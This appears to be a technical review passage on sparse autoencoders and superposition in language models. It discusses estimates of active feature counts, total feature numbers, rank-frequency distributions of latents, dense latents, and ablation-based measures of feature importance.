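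Chen and colleagues offer a proof that their training method recovers every feature when the data come from their own statistical model, in which activations are sparse sums of features with non-negative weights, and meet further conditions. It is still unknown whether language models meet those conditions. Work on calibration continues in two other papers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to check whether the scores commonly used for real SAEs track the recovery of true features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) varies how steeply firing probabilities fall off while holding the feature directions fixed, a design that would be well suited to testing how accurately SAEs estimate frequencies.

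Such a calibration applies only to models that resemble the synthetic data. The rarest feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data fires once in 2,000 inputs, so their results do not cover features that occur once in a million. They acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the depth of the hierarchies or the degree of superposition, because nobody knows these for a language model. Calibrating an SAE properly would therefore require already having rough values for the quantities it is supposed to measure.

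## How many features are there, and how many are active at once?

To apply a toy model to a real network, we need to know the number of features, n, and the mean number active at once, Ē. Ē should be easier to estimate because frequent features account for most of it. Ten million features that each fire once in a million tokens would add only 10 to Ē, even if they made up most of n.

### A first direct measurement

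Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how many features are active at once. Instead of an SAE they used sparse coding, which has no encoder and searches directly for a dictionary Φ and coefficients α that minimise

(1/N) (‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁)

The columns of X are N activations, the columns of Φ are unit-length directions, and the coefficients cannot be negative. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the directions by gradient descent and choosing the coefficients greedily. To choose the coefficients for an activation, it finds the direction with the largest inner product with that activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats with the remainder until the next coefficient would be zero or less.

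The obvious estimate of Ē is the number of non-zero coefficients, but on synthetic data this came out too high. Deng and colleagues preferred two weighted counts. The first divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one, with both averaged over the activations:

S = ‖α‖₁ / ‖α‖∞

Three features with equal coefficients give S = 3, while coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give S = 2. The second count, the normalized loss, is the whole training objective divided by λ‖α‖∞. It equals S plus a penalty for reconstruction error, so the two counts match when the reconstruction is perfect.

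To check the counts, Deng and colleagues generated activations from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions, with active features taking values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Active features therefore average one half, so they took the correct reading to be half the number of active features. Both weighted counts matched the correct reading until it reached about 20, then levelled off. This limit fell to about 16 with a larger dictionary and rose to about 32 with twice as many true features. Both counts also separated the sparse data from three kinds of data that are not sparse sums of features: Gaussian noise, a heavy-tailed version of it, and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. But in only 64 dimensions, data with 20 active features became hard to tell from the noise.

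The models were small, even for 2023. Deng and colleagues analysed the token embeddings of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, several models trained on children's stories, and four small versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For the BERT models, they also analysed every later layer on Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise, and their estimates fell in the range where the method had worked on synthetic data. In the main test, that range ended at about 20 active features. Wider embeddings had more active features, but not in proportion to their width. Within BERT, the embeddings were the sparsest, and the number of active features rose through the middle layers and fell near the end.

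Converting these readings into a value of Ē requires knowing how strongly features fire. Doubling the reading works if coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It fails if they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because their sum stays below 2 however many there are. Real coefficients may be closer to the second case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, found a few extreme values followed by a steep decline in Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. A reading of 20 could therefore miss many weakly active features.

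The readings also depend on λ. Deng and colleagues usually set it to about a tenth of the largest coefficient, and their greedy step ignores any direction whose inner product is below λ/2, so features less than about 5% as strong as the strongest count as absent. For the later BERT layers, they chose λ separately for each model so that the dictionary explained at least 98% of the variance, so differences between those models partly reflect the choice of λ. The embedding results also average over the vocabulary, so a rare token counts as much as "the", whereas Ē averages over running text.

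### Is there a correct L0?

Researchers choose an SAE's L0, so the L0 estimates Ē only if they choose it correctly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs that the chosen L0 is wrong. They built a toy data set of 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active at once, and trained SAEs on it with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. The one with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but in the one with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

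Reconstruction error would not reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to five active latents (4.88).

This is a form of hedging, caused by a low L0 instead of a missing latent. Suppose features A and B are both present with values a and b, but the limit on L0 lets only A's latent fire. If that latent points exactly along A, the squared error is b². If it tilts slightly towards B, by an amount ε, the error becomes

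(b − εa)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, this tilt reduces the loss by about 2εab. On inputs that contain A but not B, it increases the loss by about ε²a², which is much smaller. Some tilt therefore always lowers the overall loss, and training moves away from the true features even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in a smaller example with an average of two active features. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and its latents drifted into mixtures of features.

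Latents that all tilt towards the same frequent features overlap more with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average absolute overlap between all pairs of latents. In the toy data, this average is lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then applied the test to SAEs with 32,768 latents in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a probe may use only a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the open-source SAEs they found in a public catalogue have an L0 below 100.

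This is fairly good evidence that an L0 well below 100 is too low for many features in these models, but the test can't determine the best value. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stays nearly flat over a wide range above 200. In layer 12, it is lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may be too low for some features and too high for others.

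That might also explain a conflict with the earlier first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, where the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of only 25 to 100. If the best L0 depends on which features a researcher looks for, none of these values measures Ē for the whole layer.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. The SAEs in the toy experiment had a latent for every feature, but SAEs trained on language models probably do not. If a dictionary covers only some features, its best L0 should reflect how often those features fire, and would leave out the other features' contribution to Ē.

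### The settings in recent dictionaries

Researchers still choose very different settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. The table compares their settings with those of other recent work.

| Work | Model | Latents | Latents per dimension | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
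| *Sparse but Wrong* | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 14 and 16 | Many values, about 200 judged best |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | 32 | 160 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 21 | 64 |
| Vompa | Qwen3-4B | 4 times the width | 4 | 32 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini and Nemotron text embeddings | 512 to 131,072 | Up to 43 and 32 | 32 to 128 |

A good reconstruction is not enough to justify a low L0. Vompa's ordinary TopK SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B with 32 active latents, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. A different encoder, also limited to 32 latents, picks them one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It cut the increase in loss from 0.10 to 0.04, while the explained variance hardly changed. The variance in this model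 probably comes mostly from a few very large coefficients, so explained variance is a weak test of whether a dictionary captures the many smaller ones.

Peng and colleagues found further evidence that a low L0 distorts features. As they increased the size of their SAEs, the latent that best matched "starts with a" first got worse and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest ones. Some of the splitting that researchers attribute to dictionary size may therefore come from an L0 that is too low.

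### Features in the data, in the model and in the dictionary

A trained network may store only some of the n features in the data, and an SAE can find only those that the network stores. To work out n from the number of SAE latents, we would need to know how many stored features the SAE misses or duplicates, and how many features the network doesn't store.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 33.5 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the latents did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary therefore lacks latents for some things the model knows. This does not prove that the layer stores a separate feature for each borough, since the model could also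 represent a borough by combining more general features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

Peng and colleagues assumed that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features. They proved that, under certain further conditions, an SAE with M latents finds every feature whose firing probability exceeds a constant times the combined firing probability of all features outside the M most frequent. A larger SAE should therefore keep the features that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

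The results broadly agree. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% in the Gemini model and 69% in the Nemotron model had a match (an overlap of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. That is about 3,000 directions in the Gemini model. Larger SAEs had a similar number of frequent latents and a longer tail of rare ones. They also recovered labelled features such as word beginnings, cities and biological species better, with the best results at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. There was no sign that even the largest SAEs had captured all the features, and Peng and colleagues describe the true number as unknown and probably very large.

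Persistence is weakest as evidence for rare features, which matter most to the total. Frequent latents were more likely to persist, and there was no larger SAE for checking the rare latents in the largest one. The match rate also depends on the training text. SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Some of the remaining directions may be features that are common in only one collection, which would add to n. Others may be unstable latents that would have changed with a different random start, and these would not add to n.

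### How many features fit in a given width?

Theory could put an upper limit on the number of features a network stores without anyone having to find them. That limit depends on how the network reads the features. Here k is the number of features active on one input, and Ē is the average of k.

The strictest requirement is that one fixed linear map must read every feature accurately for every possible set of k active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width. As Shi and colleagues state the result, a width of order k² log n is enough for n features, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary in the range the proof covers. The number of active features affects the required width most, as in the toy models' bound. Doubling it here requires nearly four times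 the width.

Vompa relaxes the requirement. If feature directions are random, and the readings need to be accurate only with high probability for a given set of active features, the necessary width grows in proportion to k instead of k². Without noise, it is enough that

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the probability that any feature exceeds it. The formula applies to features with values of at most 1.

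We can apply the formula to Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. An error below 0.5 is just small enough for a threshold to separate a feature with value 1 from an absent one. The formula guarantees room for 160 billion features if 10 are active at once, but only about 90,000 if 20 are active. If 50 are active, it guarantees room for only 16 features, fewer than the number active, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

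An L0 of 200 is far outside the range of this guarantee. If 200 features with value 1 and random directions are active in 2,304 dimensions, the typical interference on any other feature is √(200/2304), or 0.29. About one absent feature in 22 would give a reading above 0.5, which is about 45,000 false readings on every token if the model stores a million features. Either 200 is the wrong count, or most active features are much weaker than the strongest, or their directions are far from random, or the model uses a better method than projection to read features.

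Better methods exist in principle. Shi and colleagues cite a classic result from compressed sensing that, given suitable directions, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width of only order k log(n/k). If all features are equally frequent, n/Ē equals 1/p, so this is the same bound as in the toy models. But it is useless as a cap on the number of features because its constant is unknown. With a width of 2,304 and 200 active features, a constant of 1 allows about 20 million features and a constant of 2 allows about 63,000.

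Vompa notes that a transformer could do this kind of search over several layers, and might then store features too densely for an ordinary SAE to find. It is not known how much language models do this.

A network also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks that compute simple logical functions of their inputs. Under the result's assumptions about depth and parameters, a layer of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such functions. For a width of 2,304, m²/log₂ m is about 475,000, again up to an unknown constant. The bound covers only the features that one stage of computation can produce, not those that earlier layers pass on.

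### An argument from scaling laws

Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that these storage limits conflict with what researchers know about the shape of language models. Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that for a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's loss hardly depends on whether it is wide and shallow or narrow and deep.

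Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters and about the same loss. Model B is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter as many layers. If both learn the same F features and divide them among their layers, each layer of B holds four times as many features as a layer of A in twice the width, or twice as many features per dimension. In the toy models, a higher density requires sparser features, but sparsity is a property of the data, which is the same for both. Katta concludes that superposition within layers cannot be a complete theory of representation if models with equal performance also learn identical features.

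The conclusion needs stronger assumptions than these. The compressed-sensing bound gives a minimum width for a given set of features, and a model wider than that minimum can hold more features per dimension without its features becoming sparser. The contradiction arises only if both models are at their minimum width. Dividing F by the number of layers also assumes that each feature occupies one layer, but a transformer carries information forward from layer to layer. If every layer of both models held all F features, B would have half as many per dimension as A, not twice as many. A nearly equal loss also doesn't show that two models have learned the same features.

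The argument is still a reason not to extrapolate feature counts from width alone. Katta suggests that the number of features might grow with the square of the width, as the number of parameters does. Adler and Shavit's limit on computation has nearly that form, but no one has counted stored features in a way that would show whether they grow at this rate.

### Plausible ranges

For a layer of a model like Gemma-2-2B, a defensible range for Ē is about 25 to several hundred. The low end assumes that the L0 with the cleanest first-letter latents is also right for other features. Ē is 200 to 300 if low overlap between latents identifies the correct L0 and the dictionary covers most firings. It could be as high as about 750 if the latents that were still improving at that L0 are typical. There could also be a larger number of very weak features, and whether they count depends on how strong a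 feature must be to be called active.

The range for n is far wider. If only latents that reappear across training runs are features, the stable half of the GPT-2 dictionary in the table gives about 8,500 stored features, or 11 per dimension. If every live latent in the Claude dictionary is a separate feature, that layer stores at least 12 million. If that dictionary is two orders of magnitude too small, the total is above a billion, and n also includes features the model doesn't store. If Ē is 200, the average firing probability is 2% for ten thousand features and one in five million for a billion.

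## How unevenly are firing frequencies spread across features?

Most toy experiments give every feature the same firing probability, so the average describes them all. In text, however, some properties are far more common than others. Commas turn up in almost every paragraph, while most documents never mention Rwanda. If a few features fire constantly and most hardly ever do, the average describes most of them poorly. Applying the toy models to language models therefore requires measuring the whole distribution of firing probabilities.

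### Rank-frequency curves

A rank-frequency curve lists features from the most to the least frequent and plots firing probability against rank. The best-known example is Zipf's law for words, by which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The general form is a power law,

p_r = C / r^s

where r is the rank, s is the exponent, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to the mean active count, Ē. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −s. The table gives firing probabilities for a million features with an Ē of 2.

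| Rank | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.00077 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 7.2 million | 1 in 1.3 billion |

The average firing frequency is one in 500,000 tokens in both columns, but the median feature fires once in 3.6 million tokens at exponent 1 and once in 460 million at exponent 1.5. The thousand most frequent features account for 52% of all firings at exponent 1 and 98% at exponent 1.5.

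The example uses a small Ē because a pure power law cannot produce a large one. No feature can fire on more than every token, so C is at most 1. For a million features, Ē is then at most 14.4 at exponent 1 and 2.6 at exponent 1.5. Estimates for real models start at about 25, so a real curve with these exponents has to be flatter at the top. Adding a constant β to the rank has this effect:

p_r = C / (r + β)^s

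If the most frequent feature fires on every token, an Ē of 200 requires a β of about 17 at exponent 1 and about 100 at exponent 1.5. The millionth feature then fires once in 55,000 tokens at exponent 1 and once in a million at exponent 1.5. In the simplest toy model, two equally important features stop sharing a dimension when both fire on more than 4/7 of inputs. Only 14 of the million features fire that often at exponent 1, and 46 at exponent 1.5.

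### Fits to the latents of sparse autoencoders

Researchers can't rank the features themselves, so they rank SAE latents by firing frequency, also called density. The designer's choice of L0 fixes the mean of these frequencies but not their spread. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty is proportional to the mean. For a given mean, the penalty is therefore the same whether all latents fire moderately often or a few fire constantly and the rest rarely. The spread depends on what reconstructs the activations best.

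*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) fitted the shifted power law to publicly available SAEs. The law accounted for 98% of the variation in density (R² = 0.982). For activations of GPT-2's width, the exponent was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The fit was even better for ranks 100 to 20,000, but latents beyond rank 20,000 fired less often than the law predicts.

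Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar shape in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and raised k in proportion to the number of latents, so the average latent fired on 0.39% of tokens in each SAE. On 100,000 new tokens, the fitted exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887. The curve was slightly flatter for the larger dictionaries. The rarest latents again fell below the fitted line.

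A small sample cannot explain this drop by itself. If the largest dictionary followed an exponent of 1 all the way down, its rarest latent would still fire at least 30 times in 100,000 tokens. Ayonrinde attributes the drop to training, because a latent that seldom fires gets few updates, so it stays less useful and fires even less. Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 500 times during training. The features themselves may also become rare faster than a power law predicts. Training the same dictionary for much longer would help to separate these explanations, since the tail should recover only if undertraining caused the drop.

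The exponent is also uncertain. If every latent counts as one point in the regression, most of the points lie in the tail, and a steep tail pushes the exponent up. A log-normal distribution can also look almost straight on logarithmic axes over a limited range, so a high R² doesn't establish a power law. Absorption makes general features look less frequent than they are. Some newer SAEs can't serve as evidence because their designers build the curve in. Ayonrinde's own Feature Choice SAEs, for example, assign each latent a number of firings taken from the fitted Zipf curve.

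Synthetic tests of SAEs do not yet match these curves well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an exponent of 0.5, so frequencies in their data fall more slowly with rank than latent frequencies do in either study. The skew can affect how well SAEs work. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares synthetic data in which features are equally active with data that follow a Zipf distribution. When the true feature values were available for training, small networks predicted them better on the Zipf data, scoring about 0.8 instead of 0.6. When the methods had to discover the features themselves, as they do in a language model, their results became more volatile.

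### Which concepts get a latent

Counting words in text measures frequency without an SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared such counts with the contents of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that concept.

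The more often a concept occurred, the more likely it was to have a latent. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, or a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a separate one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

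Firing frequencies in these dictionaries must be very uneven. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average live latent in the largest dictionary fired on at most one token in 40,000. Yet that dictionary had latents for about half of the concepts that are mentioned in text 300 times less often than that.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, but it doesn't pin down the exponent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses SAEs that can spend several latents on one feature, for instance because the feature is a curved surface instead of a single direction. In this model, the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n latents reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, latents accumulate on the frequent features, and the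 number of features with at least one latent grows only as

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the number of latents. Substituting D for the rank shows that the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as N^−(1+β). When β is small, this is close to 1/N whatever the value of α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents cover only 5.4 times as many features, but the frequency threshold falls by a factor of 12.6. The pattern in Claude could therefore come from an exponent near 1 with one latent per concept, or from a steeper curve with many latents on the common concepts.

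It was also unclear whether a concept needs to be frequent in the language model's training text or in the SAE's, because the two were very similar for Claude. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) varied only the SAE's training text. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2 models using 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs had more latents for medical concepts than SAEs trained on broad text, and explained up to 20% more variance. The SAE's training text must therefore affect which concepts it covers, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the language model has not stored the feature.

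The counts of mentions are also rough. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side, which catches the verb "lead" along with the metal. The search also misses descriptions of a country that never name it, although a latent for that country often fires on them.

### Latents that fire on much of the text

Dense latents, at the other end of the curve, are usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. How dense they get depends heavily on the type of SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the median firing frequency of each SAE's most active latent was at least 99% for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but 75% for BatchTopK and 60% for TopK. Latents that fire on more than 90% of inputs typically make up 0.02 to 0.04% of a dictionary, or three to seven latents out of 16,384. In one JumpReLU SAE, however, they made up 10.18%. Even in a dictionary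 of 4,096 latents, that share would add at least 375 to L0.

Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are real features or artefacts of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports evidence from GPT-2 for both views. The two densest latents were the same no matter how the SAE was trained. One fires on about 40% of tokens and is stronger later in the context. The other fires on about 35% and is stronger earlier. The TopK rule seemed to keep both from firing on more tokens, which may also explain why TopK had the lowest maximum in the newer comparison. But the ten densest latents often included pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and the less dense latent of each pair looked uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that these pairs result from failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling spurious activity in the other.

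Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a term to the training penalty. The term is proportional to the mean squared firing frequency, so it penalises frequent latents much more than rare ones. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated dense latents with only slightly worse reconstruction at the same L0, and the rest of the histogram hardly changed. Dense latents also tended to be harder to interpret than rare ones in the SAEs compared. Smith and colleagues doubt that these results are evidence that dense latents are artefacts, because the new penalty may simply break one dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret.

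In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the artefact explanation more directly. They took the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed their subspace from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but very few did. When they removed the subspace of an equally large set of sparse latents, many dense latents appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

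Sun and colleagues also have a better explanation for the opposite pairs. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to such a pair. In early layers, some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or whether a token is a content word. In the last layers, some promote words that begin with a particular letter, and others affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. Removing one direction that affects this uncertainty changed it much more than removing random latents' directions did.

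This experiment is less conclusive about individual latents, because an SAE could use the wrong directions to describe a part of the activation space that really is in use on a large share of tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the workshop version of the paper, reports that the dense subspace stays the same across random starting weights while the latents in it change. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

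Dense latents are few, but they contribute a noticeable part of Ē. In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents linked to initial letters, which they report as 20% of all dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents, which together add at least 10 to the average number of latents active per token. The share of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 of the model's 26 layers and rises in the last two.

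The pairs also distort the top of the rank-frequency curve. A signed quantity present on every token has a firing probability of 1, but an SAE splits it into two latents that can each fire on at most half the tokens if they fire equally often. An opposite pair in the 2022 toy model is two separate features sharing a dimension, but in an SAE it may be a single feature that takes up a whole dimension, so counting such pairs as superposition would overstate how much features share dimensions.

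### Frequency per token and per document

Firing frequencies also depend on the unit of text used to measure them, such as tokens or documents. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens. A latent for commas that fires on ten tokens in each document fires on 1% of tokens and in 100% of documents. A latent for medical text that fires on every token of one document in a hundred also fires on 1% of tokens, but in only 1% of documents.

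If a feature's occurrences were independent, the share of documents of length T that contain it would be

1 − (1 − p)^T

If firings are spread randomly across documents of 1,000 tokens, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens appears in nearly 100% of documents, one that fires on 0.1% of tokens appears in 63%, and one that fires once in a million tokens appears in 0.1%. The document curve is therefore flat for the most frequent features and has almost the same slope as the token curve for rare ones. Features that fire in bursts, as topic features do, fall below this document curve, so their rank relative to randomly spread features can change when frequency is counted by document instead of by token.

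Frequency per token is the relevant measure for interference, because overlapping features disturb each other only when they are active on the same token. The other studies report this measure, but Peng and colleagues, who study text-embedding models, report the share of texts on which a latent fires. Their curves are therefore not directly comparable with those from language models.

Bursts also make rare features harder to measure. If a topic fills one document in 20,000, its latent should fire 500 times on average in a 10-million-token sample of 10,000 documents. But there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no document on the topic, which would make the latent look dead. Sampling short passages from many more documents would reduce this error.

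Some dense latents in middle layers fire on long runs of tokens, but what they respond to changes from one document to the next. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 pairs of such latents and used another language model to classify which latent's examples each completion resembled. It classified 2 to 5% of the completions as unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. If these latents represent whatever the current document is about, their density doesn't measure how often any single property of text occurs.

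### Toy models with unequal frequencies

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, repeated the experiment with five features in two dimensions, but gave each feature a different firing probability. He trained eight networks for each of four combinations of frequency and importance. The networks usually represented three features, and at most four, although networks with equally sparse features can represent all five.

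When the most important features were also the most frequent, the networks gave them their own dimensions and represented few others. When the most important features were the rarest, every feature the networks represented was in superposition. Random frequencies gave a result between these two.

Jain also trained networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions and used the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix, a measure of its overall size, as a proxy for the number of features represented. The square of this norm equals that number if every represented feature has a direction of length 1. The squared norm is about 57 with equal frequencies, 25 when frequent features are important, 44 when rare features are important, and 33 when frequencies are random. But Jain does not report keeping Ē the same across these cases, so the differences may be partly due to the number of active features rather than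 the unequal frequencies.

The most surprising result was that the networks dropped the most frequent features when all features were equally important. In the pentagon experiment of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the network dropped a feature that had become too rare. A comment on Jain's post suggests that the bias can stand in for a feature that is almost always present, and the loss formula from the two-feature model supports this. The loss from dropping a feature, p/3 − p²/4, is highest at p = 2/3. It is 0.104 for a feature that fires on half of the inputs and 0.083 for one that fires on all of them. According to another comment, keeping a frequent feature also adds a lot to the loss, because it interferes with its neighbours on many inputs. A network can therefore do best by dropping both very rare and nearly constant features.

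Importance multiplies the loss from dropping a feature, which would explain why the networks kept the most frequent features when these were also the most important. Jain concludes that importance influences which features get their own dimension more than frequency does. This conclusion depends on how widely importance and frequency each vary, and he chose the ranges in his experiments himself.

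## How can the importance of a feature be measured?

A language model has no counterpart to the toy model's importance Iᵢ, so researchers have to substitute something measurable. The main candidates are ablation effects, gradient-based attributions and contributions to reconstruction, usually with SAE latents used as proxies for features.

An ablation sets a latent to zero and records how much the next-token loss rises. An attribution estimates that rise from the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent's value, so one backward pass gives estimates for all latents, while ablation needs a separate run of the model for each. A latent's contribution to reconstruction is how much the SAE's squared error rises when the latent is removed. If the latent's direction is orthogonal to all others, this rise is the mean square of its value.

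All of these can describe either the effect when the feature is active or the average over all text. If a feature affects only the tokens on which it fires, then

average effect = p × effect when active

The toy model treats a feature's firing probability p and importance I as separate parameters. If the 2022 network stores a feature perfectly and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting it to zero raises the loss by Iᵢp/3. An average ablation effect therefore already includes p, and using it as the importance in a toy model counts p twice. Suppose two features matter equally when active, but one fires on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%. Their average effects differ by a factor of 100, so the rarer feature would get a relative importance of 0.01 instead of 1. In the two-feature case, the features should share a dimension only if the firing probability is below a threshold;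 above it, dropping the less important feature gives a lower loss. The error lowers that threshold from 0.57 to 0.02.

Zeroing also exaggerates the importance of very frequent features, because a network that drops a feature can fill in its mean instead. This reduces the loss from Iᵢp/3 to Iᵢ(p/3 − p²/4). The two losses are almost the same for rare features, but for a feature that fires on every input, zeroing causes four times as much loss as filling in the mean.

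### Importance and scale

Even with a perfect list of features, the loss could not tell us a feature's importance separately from the size of its values. Consider a version of the toy model with separate encoder and decoder weights. Multiply the values of feature i by c, divide its encoder weights by c, and multiply its decoder weights and output bias by c. The hidden activations stay exactly the same, and the output for feature i becomes c times as large. Its error term is then

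(Iᵢ / c²)(cxᵢ − cx′ᵢ)² = Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

if we also divide the importance by c². A feature with values around 1 and an importance of 4 is therefore indistinguishable from one with values around 2 and an importance of 1.

The original 2022 model avoids this problem because it uses the same matrix to store and to read features, so it can't rescale one without the other. Language models have separate weights for writing and reading. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with separate weights to compute absolute values, some of its neurons stored one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, and had output weights of ½ and 2 that compensated for the difference. In such a network, the length of a stored direction alone is weak evidence of a feature's importance.

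Only the product of a feature's importance and its mean squared value is independent of the scale chosen for the feature. Ablation measures this product, so ablation effects don't depend on the scale either. To convert them into importances for a toy model, researchers have to fix a scale, for instance by setting every feature's mean squared value when active to 1. The importance is then the average rise in loss per firing when the feature is ablated.

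### Ablation effects across thousands of latents

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked all live latents by ablation effect in SAEs for nine models, and also examined a tenth, Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64 and four latents per dimension on a middle layer of each model. They zeroed one latent at a time on roughly 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the average rise in loss, in nats, relative to running the model on the complete SAE reconstruction. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 10%.

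The largest effects were mostly artefacts. Many language models produce a few extremely large activation values, often on the first token of a text. Because of these values, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the chosen layer lies along a single direction in the ten models. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent, or with several latents that point partly along it and whose other components cancel.

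Ablating a single latent is misleading when latents partly cancel each other. Suppose an activation of size a lies along a given direction, and the SAE reconstructs it from two latents that each point 80° away from it, on opposite sides. Removing both latents causes a squared error of a². Removing just one causes an error of 8.3a², because nothing then cancels the sideways component of the remaining latent.

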